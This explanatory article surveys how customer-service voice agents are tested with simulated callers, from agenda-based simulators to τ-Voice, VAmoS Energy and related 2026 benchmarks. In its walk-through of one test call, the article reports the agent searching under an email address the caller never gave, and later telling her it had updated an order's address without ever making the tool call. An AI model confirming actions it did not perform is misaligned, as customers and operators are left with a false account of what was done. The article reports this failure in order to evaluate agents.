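# Testing Customer-Service Voice Agents with Simulated Callers: Several Requests, Interruptions, Bad Lines and Unrelated Talk

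## What a simulated customer call is, and how it differs from a single test question

A simulated customer call is a test in which a computer program plays a customer and holds a spoken conversation with an AI customer-service agent. The program, or simulated caller, has a reason for calling, some facts about the customer's account and a manner of speaking. The conversation continues until the agent has met the caller's request or the caller gives up, and the testers then compare what the agent did with what it should have done. No real customer is involved, so a mistake such as cancelling the wrong order does no harm. The same method works for text chats, where the program is usually called a "simulated user".

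### The agent, its tools and its policy

*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a voice agent as a system that takes in speech, keeps track of the conversation or task, chooses a response or an action, and produces speech or some other observable result. In customer service, the agent can also look up and change the company's records through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "cancel order" with the order number filled in.

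A policy, the company's written rules, limits what the agent may do with its tools, and an agent can sound pleasant while breaking it. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier text-only tests into a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for voice agents. In its online shop, the agent must first identify the caller by email address or by name and postal code. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get a clear yes. It can change the items in an order only once, so it has to collect every change the customer wants before it acts.

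Many voice agents are pipelines in which speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a text model decides what to do, and speech synthesis reads out the reply. A speech-to-speech model handles all three steps itself, taking in audio and producing audio. Xu and colleagues compare the two designs. A pipeline leaves readable text between its stages, so a developer can find out whether a wrong refund began with a misheard word or a bad decision. But it adds delay, passes errors from one stage to the next, and loses tone and overlapping speech when it turns sound into text. A speech-to-speech model can keep those cues, but its decisions are harder to inspect.

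The division between these designs has blurred. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, also describes a speech model that handles the conversation and passes reasoning and tool calls to a separate model. OpenAI opened the speech model to developers on September 10, 2026, and announced it in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A caller can ask about an order and add a detail while the second model is still checking the order.

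GPT-Live is also full duplex, which means that both sides can speak and listen at the same time, as on a telephone. In a half-duplex system, they take turns, as on a walkie-talkie. Unlike a half-duplex agent, a full-duplex agent may receive sound from the caller's end while it is speaking, and it has to decide whether to stop.

### Why a fixed list of questions cannot test a conversation

A single test question is a fixed input with a known right answer, such as a recorded request to cancel an order and the tool call that should follow. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. OpenAI advises developers to start with them, using synthetic one-turn requests and then recordings of real people, before adding a simulated caller for a continuous conversation.

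A fixed script runs into trouble at the caller's second sentence, because it depends on the agent's first. A caller who has forgotten their email address will respond differently if the agent asks for it than if the agent asks for a name and postal code. The scriptwriter has to guess which question will come. If the agent takes a sensible path the scriptwriter did not foresee, the next scripted line answers a question the agent did not ask. Researchers who wanted to train dialogue systems on recorded conversations met the same problem twenty years ago. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) pointed out that the best way to run a conversation may not occur anywhere in the recordings. By that argument, a larger collection would not solve the problem.

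Errors also carry forward. *𝜏-voice*, Sierra's introduction to the benchmark it developed, describes a customer who calls from a busy street with an accent that the agent handles badly. The agent gets the name wrong, so the identity check fails. It then has to ask for the spelling, hear the letters correctly, and run the check again with a name pieced together from several turns. A speech-recognition test would record one wrong word, and a tool-call test would supply the correct name at the start. Neither would show whether the agent can recover from its mistake.

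Testers therefore write a scenario, the specification of one test call. It sets out who is calling, what they want, what they know and how they behave, and, for a voice test, how the caller and the line sound. It leaves most of the wording open so the caller can respond to whatever the agent does. It also includes what the caller doesn't know. For example, if a customer cannot remember her email address, the agent has to identify her some other way. Testers can make the call harder with stress conditions, such as street noise or an extra request. They never show the agent the scenario or the record of changes they expect to find at the end.

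### Simulated users before language models

In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed testing spoken dialogue systems against a statistical model of the user. The model, which Schatzmann and colleagues describe in their 2005 review, worked with dialogue acts, labels such as "provide departure city", so it did not have to imitate real wording or sound. It picked the user's next act from the probability P(a_u | a_s), where a_s is the system's last act and a_u is the user's reply, and ignored everything earlier in the conversation. Each reply could therefore fit the question before it while the conversation as a whole made no sense, because the simulated user kept changing goals or repeating information. Later researchers tied the replies to an explicit goal.

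*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) offers a compact way to do this. It describes the user's state as a goal plus an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (a bar, in the centre, serving beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack, a list from which the program takes the top item first. It holds everything the user still has to convey, with a goodbye at the bottom, and each thing the system says can add new items to the top. In the paper's example, the system wrongly takes the user to want a wine bar and asks about price in the same turn. This adds a correction and the answer "cheap" to the stack, with the correction on top. The simulated user therefore corrects the mistake first and gives the price a turn later, much as a person would. The researchers could set the simulator's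 few probabilities by hand. When 40 people then used a system that had learned its strategy from this simulator, they got a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations. That was encouraging, although finding a bar in a fictitious town is a much narrower job than running a returns desk.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) observed that existing tests of tool use gave the agent everything it needed in one opening instruction, while many dialogue tests relied on stored conversations. In their *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer and converses with the agent live, in writing. The agent has a policy and tools for reading and changing a shop's or an airline's database. The customer has an instruction hidden from the agent and cannot see the agent's tool calls.

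One of these customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions. If she can have only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both figures. Her instruction adds that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The language model writes new lines for her in every run. Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran trials and revised the instructions until each allowed only one correct final state of the database. A program can therefore check the final records however the conversation went, and testers can repeat a task to see whether the agent succeeds every time.

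A customer in τ-bench can only talk, but someone whose mobile data has stopped working also has to do things like check the status bar or restart the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds telephone-service tasks in which both the agent and the customer have tools. The simulated customer has a mock phone with 15 functions that read its state and 15 that change it. The agent can turn on roaming in the company's system, but it cannot operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through those steps.

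Barres and colleagues assemble each of these tasks from small parts. One function creates a fault, for instance by switching on airplane mode, another repairs it, and a third checks that the service works again. They combined faults to produce 2,285 tasks and chose 114 of them for the benchmark. The customer's answers about the phone, such as what the status bar shows, come from the phone's recorded state, which leaves the language model less room to invent them. The customer is deliberately weaker than the agent. It uses its tools when the agent asks and does not plan a repair of its own, because otherwise the test might measure the customer's skill at fixing phones.

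### One call in full

Ray and colleagues adapted these tasks to speech and give a complete transcript of one call, Task 41. The caller is Mei Patel, a customer of the online shop. She has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that may be too hard for her child, and she wants to exchange it for the easiest one, with the fewest pieces. She may also have typed her address wrongly, and wants it corrected in her profile and on all her orders. She knows her name and her address, 445 Maple Drive in Fort Worth, but not her email address. In the scenario she is brief, polite and forgetful. A speech synthesiser gives her a Sichuan accent, and the software adds street noise, car horns and short gaps to the audio. The agent is Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio, a speech-to-speech model that Google released in December 2025. To succeed, it must make four changes: swap the jigsaw, correct the address in the profile,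 and correct it on each of two orders.

Mei begins to explain at 5 seconds. At 8 seconds the agent says "Hello!" over her. This is an interruption, meaning that one side cuts into the other's turn by speaking before they have finished. The transcript marks five interruptions by the agent, although a summary table in the same paper lists two. Worse, at 22 seconds the agent searches for her account under an email address that she never gave. The search fails, so Mei has to spell out her name, and the agent interrupts her after the first letter of her surname. The agent finds her account a minute into the call.

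At 68 seconds, the agent is asking which problem to take first when Mei interrupts with "Jigsaw first." A caller who interrupts in this way has heard enough and wants to speak, so the agent should stop and then answer. It does stop, but then it says nothing for five seconds, until Mei speaks again and asks for the easiest puzzle.

At 82 seconds, while the agent is checking that it has understood the exchange, Mei says "Give me a moment" to someone else. This is side speech, which is any speech or sound on the line that isn't meant for the agent, including a television in the room. The agent breaks off and replies, "Sure, take your time." The reply overlaps with Mei's next sentence, and she stops at "Yes, the one wi–". Ray and colleagues count the reply as an error because Mei was speaking to somebody else. But the agent had only the audio to judge by, and many human clerks would also have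 thought she was speaking to them.

By 113 seconds into the call, the agent has found the order and asks whether it is the right one. Mei says, "Yeah, that's it," but the agent keeps talking about puzzles with fewer pieces. This is a failure to yield under the benchmark's rule, which requires an agent to stop within two seconds of an interruption. It did little harm here because Mei was agreeing. If she had said "no, the other one" and the agent had kept talking, it could have gone on to deal with the wrong order.

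Eight seconds later, at 121 seconds, she says "mm-hmm" while the agent is still listing the options, and the agent correctly keeps talking. Her "mm-hmm" is a backchannel, a short sound a listener makes to show attention without trying to take a turn. Selectivity is how reliably an agent ignores backchannels, coughs and side speech. The agent hears both "mm-hmm" and "Yeah, that's it" as about a second of sound over its own voice, and it has to tell them apart while it is talking.

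The most serious failure comes a little later and is easy to miss. The agent asks whether Mei would like one of the 500-piece puzzles, and she says "Yes, please". After another five seconds of silence, she moves on to her address. The agent corrects it in her profile but never returns to the puzzle, so that exchange does not happen. The simulated caller may be partly responsible, because its general instructions are to check in when the agent goes quiet for long, and it changed the subject instead.

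Mei then asks for the new address on all her orders. The agent offers to update one of them, she agrees, and it says it has. But it never made the tool call to update that order, and it never mentioned the other one. She thanks it and ends the call after three minutes with one of the four changes made. OpenAI warns developers that a natural-sounding confirmation does not prove that the agent completed the action.

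## How a simulated caller is built and kept to its scenario

A simulated caller has to respond to whatever the agent says and still remain the customer in the scenario. These demands conflict because a caller that can say anything can also make up an email address that the customer in the scenario has forgotten, and the test then measures something its designers did not intend. Testers mostly build callers in one of three ways. Some play recordings to the agent. Some have a text model write the caller's lines for a speech synthesiser, and pause the call while the lines are being prepared. Others connect the agent to a live voice model and let the call run in real time.

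### Recorded callers

Recordings give the tester the most control. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a caller asks for a table on August 7 and immediately corrects the date to August 6. Every version of the agent hears the same recording, so if one version books the right day and another does not, the caller cannot be the reason. OpenAI prefers recordings of real people because they capture real accents and the sound of real microphones and rooms. The tester can also have the same request recorded in a different voice or over a worse line to find out whether that change makes the agent fail.

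But a recording cannot react, so OpenAI does not use recordings to test how an agent handles clarifying questions, gives way to an interruption or recovers from a mistake. As a partial workaround, OpenAI lets the tester give the agent the earlier part of a conversation as text and then play a single line, such as "Please make it 7 p.m." The agent has to find the name and the date in the text. The tester can then check a late point in a conversation with little effort, although the agent might have handled the earlier part differently.

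He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Joi-Bench-Task*, mention another compromise: APEX-Voice, a benchmark whose caller chooses among recorded lines according to how far the task has progressed. Such a caller can react, but only with lines recorded in advance.

### A clock that can stop

The caller in τ-Voice, the benchmark behind Mei Patel's call, can say something new every time. GPT-4.1, a text model, writes her lines and an ElevenLabs synthesiser reads them out. On a live line, she would often reply late. Ray and colleagues report that the simulator's processing took up to about 1.5 seconds in 95% of cases, while *Prompts versus Rules* (Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the usual gap between human speakers at 110 to 130 milliseconds.

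Ray and colleagues avoid the problem by exploiting how the voice services of OpenAI (Realtime), Google (Gemini Live) and xAI (Grok) keep time. These services measure time by the audio they have received rather than by real time, so no time passes in the call when no audio arrives. The test software can therefore pause the call until the caller's model finishes, then continue without a gap in the audio the agent receives.

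The call advances in ticks of 200 milliseconds. In each tick, the caller's side and the agent's side exchange exactly 200 milliseconds of audio, which may be silent. Both can talk in the same tick, so speech can overlap. Ray and colleagues describe four steps on the caller's side: the software generates the words, turns them into speech in the chosen voice, mixes in sounds from the caller's surroundings, and degrades the result as a telephone line would.

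The agent's speech does not arrive in neat slices. A voice service may send a whole second of it at once, so the software keeps a buffer, a queue of speech that it has received but not yet played. Ray and colleagues define what happens in tick t as follows:

a_t = (B_(t−1) ⊕ ã_t)[0 : τ]

B_t = ∅ if there is an interruption; otherwise B_t = (B_(t−1) ⊕ ã_t)[τ :]

Here ã_t is the audio that arrives from the agent during the tick, B_(t−1) is the queue left from the previous tick, ⊕ joins the two end to end, and τ is 200 milliseconds. The software plays the first 200 milliseconds of the joined audio as a_t and keeps the rest as the new queue, B_t.

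Suppose the queue is empty and the agent sends 1,000 milliseconds of speech. The software plays 200 and keeps 800. In the next tick, 300 more arrive and the software plays another 200, which leaves 900. If the caller interrupts now and the software does not empty the queue, the caller will hear the agent for another 900 milliseconds, even if the agent's model stops at once. A long answer in the queue could play for many more seconds, and the test would wrongly record a failure to yield. The software therefore empties the queue when the caller interrupts. If the model keeps generating speech, the caller will still hear the agent, because whatever arrives in the next tick plays as usual.

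The caller's language model gets the agent's words as text, and the text often arrives before the sound. If the model saw a whole sentence early, it could answer a question that the agent had not finished asking. The software therefore releases the text in proportion to the audio it has played:

T_t = T[0 : (A_played / A_total) · |T|]

T is the full text of the utterance, |T| its length, A_played the amount of audio played so far and A_total the amount received. For an utterance of 90 characters that lasts six seconds, the software gives the model the first 30 characters after two seconds. When the model had to decide whether Mei should cut in with "Jigsaw first", the text it was given ended at "Which would you like to do fir". The formula assumes an even speaking rate. An order number such as #W4082615 has nine characters but takes several seconds to read aloud, so the text would lag a little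 behind the audio before the number and run ahead of it afterward.

The software must also turn the call into a script, because a language model reads a conversation one line after another, while in a full-duplex call both sides may talk at once. If two stretches of speech do not overlap, or overlap only partly, the one that began earlier goes first. If one lies entirely inside the other, as when Mei says "mm-hmm" during a long explanation, the software splits the explanation at the point where her "mm-hmm" ends and inserts the "mm-hmm" there.

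The script shows the timing of speech only roughly. According to the call log, Mei said "Yeah, that's it" while the agent was saying "We can exch–". In the script her model received eight seconds later, that line comes one sentence further on, after "The puzzle you have is 1000 piec–".

### When the caller speaks and when it gives way

Fixed timers govern most of the caller's turn-taking. These are the default settings in τ-Voice:

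| Situation | What the caller does |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has stopped talking | Replies after 1 second of silence |
| The caller has spoken and the agent has not answered | Speaks again after 5 seconds |
| The agent talks over the caller | Stops after 1 second |
| The caller has interrupted and the agent talks on | Stops after 5 seconds |
| The agent is in the middle of a turn | Checks every 2 seconds whether to interrupt or say "mm-hmm" |

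The timers explain much of the rhythm of Mei Patel's call. Three times in the log, she falls silent exactly one second after the agent starts talking over her. The agent's two silences of about five seconds ended because her timer allowed her to speak again, so it is unclear whether the agent would have answered after six seconds or not at all.

Deciding when to interrupt takes judgement, so Ray and colleagues leave it to a language model. Every ten ticks while the agent is speaking, the software sends the model the script and a prompt to answer only yes or no on whether the caller should cut in now. The prompt tells the model to consider whether the caller has heard enough to understand, has a reply or correction ready, or has just heard the information she wanted. A separate prompt covers backchannels and includes the instruction "When in doubt, say NO". It allows a backchannel only after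 at least two substantial sentences from the agent, never during a question, and about once every four to six sentences.

Wang and colleagues tested these prompts in 20 shop calls. Over 346 agent turns, the caller interrupted 219 times, or on almost two turns out of three, and gave only 13 backchannels (murmurs of agreement). The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. The interruption prompt depends on whether the caller has "heard enough", which is often true well before the agent finishes, while the backchannel prompt instructs the model to keep quiet whenever it is unsure.

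Wang and colleagues replace the language model with plain rules. Their caller works in real time over an ordinary telephone connection and considers interrupting whenever the agent pauses for 200 milliseconds in the middle of a turn. It interrupts if the agent has said at least 12 words, is not asking a question, and has been talking for at least 10 − 8.5β seconds. The tester sets β between 0 (no interruptions) and 1. The caller must listen for about 7.5 seconds before interrupting when β is 0.3, and 1.5 seconds when it is 1. Raising β from 0.3 to 1 increased interruptions from 0.24 to 0.54 per agent turn, so the tester can roughly control how often the caller interrupts. Wang and colleagues did not compare the results with human calls, so their study does not show whether the interruptions make the caller more like a real customer.

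### The caller's instructions

Ray and colleagues set out what the τ-Voice caller may say in a long prompt that combines general rules for telephone calls, a style of speaking and the scenario. Under the general rules, the caller should say little at first and give details only when the agent asks. A caller might say "It's not working", then "The app" when asked what isn't working, and "Your mobile app" only when asked which one. If the agent wants several facts, the caller should give them one at a time. The scenario can override these rules. Mei's scenario requires her to mention both of her problems at the start, in a set order, so she opens with the jigsaw and the address together.

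The prompt also specifies how details should sound when spoken. The model must give an email address as "john underscore doe at gmail dot com" and separate letters and digits with commas, as in "J, O, H, N", so that they sound like someone spelling a name over the telephone. If the agent cannot make something out, the caller may repeat it once or twice.

Anything that is not in the scenario counts as unknown. If the scenario gives no order number, for example, the caller must not make one up and should say that she doesn't have it. The model ends the call by writing one of three markers, which indicate that the agent has met the request, that the call is being transferred to another agent, or that the scenario doesn't contain enough information to go on. The third marker gives the model an alternative to inventing an answer.

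If the agent says nothing for a long time, the caller asks something like "Hello? Are you still there?" without adding new information. After two unanswered attempts, the caller acts annoyed and hangs up. Without this rule, a broken agent could keep a test call open until the 20-minute time limit.

These instructions are only requests to a language model, and some of them conflict. Under the general rules, the caller should say "um" and "uh" often, but under the style for a terse speaker, it should avoid filler words. Wang and colleagues suspected that this contradiction was suppressing the hesitations, so they deleted the line about avoiding fillers and tried the prompt on three models. The number of hesitations barely changed, so correcting the prompt was not enough to make the models follow it.

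### What the stopped clock gives and what it leaves out

The stopped clock lets the tester choose the best language model for the caller regardless of its speed. It also gives precise control over timing. With the same random seed, a car horn sounds and the line drops out at the same points in every run, though the wording on both sides still varies. To check whether the stops disturb an agent, Ray and colleagues added five-second delays and saw no ill effects.

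Other benchmarks have adopted the design. *DuplexWorld* (2026) uses the same 200-millisecond ticks, so a slow agent and a fast one meet each event at the same point in the call. One model writes the caller's words, and another decides when to interrupt. He et al. extend the τ-Voice caller so that the progress of a tool call or of the agent's speech can trigger the caller's actions.

Tools in τ-Voice answer at once, so the agent never has to keep a customer on the line while a slow system looks for an order. The ticks do not require this, since He and colleagues give their tools running times of up to 60 seconds on the same kind of clock. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that their caller is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory.

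As a further simplification, the τ-Voice caller reads the agent's transcript and never hears its voice. Ray and colleagues defend this with a check of 91 failed calls, in all of which reviewers found the agent's speech intelligible. This is good evidence that agents speak clearly, but weaker evidence that the transcript always matches the speech. If the transcript contains the right confirmation code but the agent says one digit wrong, a real customer would write down the wrong code, and the simulated caller cannot detect the error.

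GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model, requires a continuous stream of audio at normal speed, and OpenAI tells developers that their test software cannot pause the clock between exchanges. He and colleagues compared five voice agents and had to run GPT-Live in real time, while the other four used a clock that pauses between exchanges. If the simulated caller takes a second and a half to produce a reply, the reply reaches GPT-Live that much later, so some of the difference between its results and the others' may come from the test. He and colleagues also quote a score for GPT-Live from Sierra's τ-Voice leaderboard, so someone has evidently run those tasks with it, presumably also in real time.

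### Callers that run in real time

A live voice model can keep up with any agent because it takes in and produces sound, as a person would. OpenAI uses GPT-Live itself as the caller in its tests of whole conversations. The model receives an opening request, a private goal, a personality and an agenda. No outside program controls turn-taking, so pauses and overlaps arise from the conversation between the two models.

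Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, do the same with Google's Gemini Live. Their benchmark, VAmoS Energy, consists of calls to an electricity company's billing line. Each caller gets a name, some private knowledge, an opening line and a list of requests, and is either calm or angry. Angry callers are curt and become more forceful if the agent misunderstands, but they are not told to demand a supervisor. Both kinds of caller must make their requests in the order given, with the same amounts and the same conditions for saying yes. Because the angry and calm callers have different tasks, comparing their results does not show how much the customer's manner matters.

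A live caller gives the tester much less control than τ-Voice does. Meyer and colleagues can fix the caller's personality and background noise for each run, but her wording varies every time, and they cannot set the second at which she interrupts. The voice model also has to listen, speak and remember its list all at once. Sometimes it skips a request, states a figure it should have asked for, or hangs up while the agent is still working. Meyer and colleagues remove the calls in which they find such faults, whether the agent passed or failed.

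A caller can also run in real time without being a single voice model. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses a pipeline hosted by ElevenLabs. Scribe v2.2 Realtime transcribes the agent's speech, GPT-5.1 writes the caller's reply, and a conversational version of the Eleven v3 voice speaks it. Unlike the τ-Voice caller, this one depends on speech recognition to follow the agent, so it can mishear. Its replies are still written before they are spoken, so testers can compare the text with the audio.

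Bogavelli and colleagues put more effort than the others into keeping the caller to its scenario. Besides a goal and a personality, each scenario contains a decision tree that fixes the customer's choices in advance. For example, the customer might accept an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra and otherwise decline. As in τ-bench, only one final state of the records counts as correct, so if the caller were free to accept or decline the flight, an agent could do everything right and still fail.

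The rules for hanging up are also stricter. The caller may give up after five turns without progress, but it must never hang up in the same turn that it gives information or approves an action, because the agent still needs time to act.

After each call, a program checks that the conversation ended properly. A language model then reads the transcript and the tool calls, looking for five faults in the caller:

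- asking for changes outside its goal
- hanging up too early
- withholding something the agent needed
- repeating a request that the agent had already carried out
- departing from the decision tree

Another model checks the caller's speech for names or codes that the synthesiser garbled. If a call fails any of these checks, the software runs it again.

Rerunning faulty calls keeps the number of calls per scenario the same for every agent. Removing them, as Meyer and colleagues do, can leave one agent with fewer hard calls, a risk they acknowledge. But rerunning can also bias the scores, because an agent that talks confusingly may cause the caller to go wrong more often, and replacing those calls with smoother ones hides some of the agent's weakness.

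### An examiner with a list of stages

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a live voice model, OpenAI's gpt-realtime, a staged plan to keep it to its scenario. This model is called the examiner. In one scenario, it plays a diner booking a table. It has to ask for dinner tonight or tomorrow, then give the party size and ask for a window seat, then leave a name and number, and finally ask the agent to confirm the place, time and party. The examiner moves on only when the agent has dealt with the current stage. Until then, it repeats or rephrases the request, and it must not reveal anything from a later stage. It ends with a fixed sentence so that a program can detect the end of the conversation.

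The plan is simpler than the agenda in Schatzmann and colleagues' 2007 simulator, where a misunderstanding put a correction on top of the stack and changed what the user said next. The plan's order never changes, which makes conversations with different agents easy to compare. But it also makes the examiner less like a customer, who may mention the window seat first or give up after asking twice. Lin and colleagues give the agent no tools, so it never books a table in any system. A language model judges the conversation from its transcript.

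The examiner has a fast and a slow version. The fast one may speak as soon as the agent has dealt with a stage, even if the agent is still talking, and may offer backchannels. The slow one waits until the agent finishes or pauses for a long time. Both run live, with audio passing in each direction in 10-millisecond slices. Ray and colleagues object that testers cannot set the exact moment of an interruption this way, as they can with Ray and colleagues' own ticks.

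The examiner does not always follow its plan either. *SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) used the 200 scenarios of Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 to test the examiner instead of the agent, with the same voice model as its partner throughout. As the examiner, GPT-Realtime followed most individual instructions but often failed to complete all four goals in order. Calls stopped after two minutes, which left little time to repeat a request, so poor responses from the partner may have caused some of these failures.

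Zheng and colleagues address this by dividing the work between two models. A full-duplex voice model called SteerablePlex listens and talks, while a text model follows the conversation and keeps track of the goals. Every two seconds, the text model decides whether to send the voice model a short instruction, such as "Ask for a latte", to hold it back or to send nothing. The voice model needed training to use these instructions well. Rewarding it only for reaching each goal might have led it to blurt out the request at any moment or keep talking over its partner, so the researchers also rewarded it for sounding natural and taking turns properly.

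The training material made a large difference. A version trained only on single instructions still had trouble completing four goals in order. Another version, trained on conversations generated from the benchmark's own scenarios, beat GPT-Realtime both at reaching the goals and at keeping them in order, including on 20 scenarios that Zheng and colleagues had kept out of its training. However, those 20 have the same four-stage form as the rest, and a customer with a damaged parcel and a forgotten password may not follow such an orderly sequence.

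## Several requests in one call, and requests that change midway

Mei Patel called about a jigsaw and an address, and the agent lost track of the jigsaw once she moved on to the address. A test can reveal this failure only if the simulated caller has more than one request. Customers also change their requests during a call. They correct a date, drop a request because the problem has gone away, or remember another while the agent is still looking up the first.

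Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 cover these difficulties. In VAmoS Energy, the electricity-company benchmark from Veris AI, the caller works through a fixed list of two to four requests. In Joi-Bench-Task, from Tencent, the caller makes five requests at once and then changes the list while the agent's tools are still running.

### Building a long call out of short ones

Rory, the agent in VAmoS Energy, has sixteen tools. It can explain bills, take payments, set up instalment plans and switch customers to paperless billing. Before it accesses a customer's account, it must check the account number, the full name and one further detail, such as the postal code. Its policy also includes finer rules, such as not recording a payment when a customer promises to pay next week.

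The right answer to a second request can depend on the outcome of the first. A customer who pays $50 and then asks what she owes should hear the new balance. Working out such answers by hand for thousands of calls would be slow and error-prone, so Meyer and colleagues wrote the utility's policy as a program that computes what should happen to an account after each request.

The method starts with 112 single-request calls. It adds a second request to one of these and runs the program. It keeps the new call if the second request is still valid on the account after the earlier actions, adds a requirement of its own, and does not come after a transfer to a human. It can then extend the accepted call in the same way, up to four requests. This produced 2,008 valid calls, which draw on 70 of the 112 starting requests.

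Meyer and colleagues also require that when the agent should refuse a request, the reason for refusing must have existed when the call began. For example, the agent should refuse a second instalment plan to a customer who already has one. The rule excludes calls in which the customer sets up the first plan and asks for another a minute later, although a real customer might do that. In such a call, an agent that had failed to set up the first plan would have no valid reason to refuse the second.

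One of the combined calls is about paperless billing. The caller asks whether it is switched on, then asks the agent to switch it on after confirming where the bills will go. The agent has to verify the caller, report the current setting, read the email address aloud, wait for the caller to respond, and then change the setting. An agent that switches it on immediately fails the call, even though the account ends up in the right state, because the caller never confirmed the address. If the agent then answers the first question from the changed record, it also wrongly tells the caller that paperless billing was already on.

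Each call has three sets of checks. The agent must not use or disclose account information before verifying the caller. It must make exactly the expected changes, in the right order and with the right values. It must also meet the remaining requirements, such as reading out the email address. A call counts as complete only if all three sets pass, so an agent that handles three of four requests correctly scores the same as one that handles none.

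### Does each extra request make the others harder?

During development, Meyer and colleagues ran a reference agent on the 112 single requests and on some of the combinations. The table compares the agent's results with a simple prediction and with the later main run of fourteen systems.

| Requests in the call | Predicted from single requests | Development runs | Main run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
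| 1 | | 84% (94 of 112) | |
| 2 | 70% | 74% (29 of 39) | 56.3% |
| 3 | 59% | 63% (32 of 51) | 34.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% (27 of 106) | 23.8% |

The prediction assumes that every request succeeds 84% of the time, whatever else the caller has asked for. Two requests would then both succeed in 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%, of calls. In the development runs, calls with two or three requests succeeded slightly more often than predicted, while calls with four succeeded only half as often as predicted.

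Because the groups contain different requests, the comparison is only suggestive evidence that the agent copes with three requests and loses track at the fourth. The four-request calls may have included more of the difficult requests, and 39 and 51 calls are small samples.

Multiplying the rates also gives only a rough estimate, because some failures ruin the whole call. An agent that never verifies the caller fails whether she has one request or four. If such failures are common, the success rate on long calls should be somewhat higher than the multiplied figure, which may be why it is higher in the second and third rows.

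Meyer and colleagues used a refined version of the same multiplication to choose their final test calls. They estimated a success probability for each starting request from the development results, and predicted the success of a combined call as

P(call) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for its n requests. Three requests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for instance, would give a call a predicted success of about 0.50. Meyer and colleagues then selected 100 difficult calls, using at most one ordering of any set of requests and at most five calls per account. Six of the calls have two requests, 30 have three and 64 have four.

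The calls were chosen for difficulty, so the mix is unlike an ordinary day at a billing line. Almost three-quarters of the calls include switching on paperless billing after confirming the email address. In a quarter, the agent must refuse a one-month instalment plan. The scores therefore describe performance on hard calls and are not a forecast of an electricity company's own failure rate.

### Fourteen systems on the hard calls

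Between September 24 and 28, 2026, Meyer and colleagues ran each of fourteen systems three times on every call. They made 4,200 calls and counted 3,798 after removing those spoiled by faults in the test. Completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 44.7%, with an overall rate of 29.1%.

Grok Voice, running the model grok-voice-think-fast-2.0, came first, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live with 40.1% and GPT-Live 1 with 39.2%. The differences among the three are within the margin of error. All three are speech-to-speech systems, though GPT-Live 1 passed its tool calls to a separate text model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

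A pipeline agent built with Pipecat, a software framework that connects the separate parts of such an agent, ranked last, completing 17.3% of its calls. It used Deepgram's speech recognition, GPT-4.1 mini as its text model and ElevenLabs' speech synthesis. An agent built with another framework, LiveKit, used the same three models and completed 29.4%. The gap is too large to be chance, so it must come from the software around the models or its settings. Meyer and colleagues built both agents themselves and acknowledge that a vendor might have tuned its own product better.

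These overall figures also include the quarter of calls in which a television was playing in the background. Few of those calls succeeded, so the figures would be higher for callers in quiet rooms. Meyer and colleagues' earlier benchmark, VAmoS Bench, had clean audio and one request per call, and its best agent completed 71%. But it tested different agents and dealt with credit cards instead of electricity bills, so the extra requests may not explain the difference.

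The completion rate fell as the number of requests rose, from 56.3% for two to 34.9% for three and 23.8% for four. Grok Voice dropped from 81% to 46% and then to 40%, and a pipeline from the company Gradium dropped from 71% to 24% and then to 15%. Thirteen of the fourteen systems did worse with four requests than with two. The exception, Vapi, did badly throughout, and far more of its calls were excluded than of any other system's. The two-request scores are the least certain, since they come from six different calls and at most 18 attempts per system.

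Again the groups contain different requests, so the decline does not measure the effect of adding a request to an otherwise identical call. If requests succeeded independently of each other, these figures would imply a success rate per request of about 75% for two requests (0.75 × 0.75 is 56%) and about 70% for three and for four. So the main run gives little sign of the sudden collapse at the fourth request that appeared in development. At 70% per request, an agent would complete about a quarter of four-request calls even if the length of the conversation had no effect. Shared failures, such as those caused by the television, could be hiding some additional harm from length.

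### What gets lost

Meyer and colleagues describe three recurring failures. Sometimes the caller confirms an action and raises her next request, and the agent moves on without carrying out the confirmed action. In other calls the agent leaves out a figure the caller asked for, or states the wrong policy limit.

The limits are easy to get wrong because they depend on the customer. An instalment plan can last up to 60, 36, 12 or 6 months depending on income, and up to 6 months if the company has no income on record. Some callers ask for a longer plan than they are allowed. The agent must tell them this, and it fails if it sets up a shorter plan without saying so.

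Agents followed the rule against using or disclosing account information before verification in 99.0% of the calls graded, but made the right account changes in only 54.8%. The first figure slightly overstates how well they did, since an agent that never verifies anyone and does nothing also follows the rule.

Every system failed the same three of the 100 calls. In each, the customer's bill is paid up but an instalment on a separate payment plan is overdue. The general account tool covers only the bill, so it returns zero arrears. The agents repeated that figure without checking the plan, which they could have seen with another tool. A company could probably avoid this error by changing what the account tool returns. However, Meyer and colleagues did not confirm that these calls can be solved, because no agent they ran passed them.

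### Changing the list while the agent is working

The callers in VAmoS Energy never change their requests during a call. Joi-Bench-Task (He et al., November 2026) tests what happens when the list of requests changes midway.

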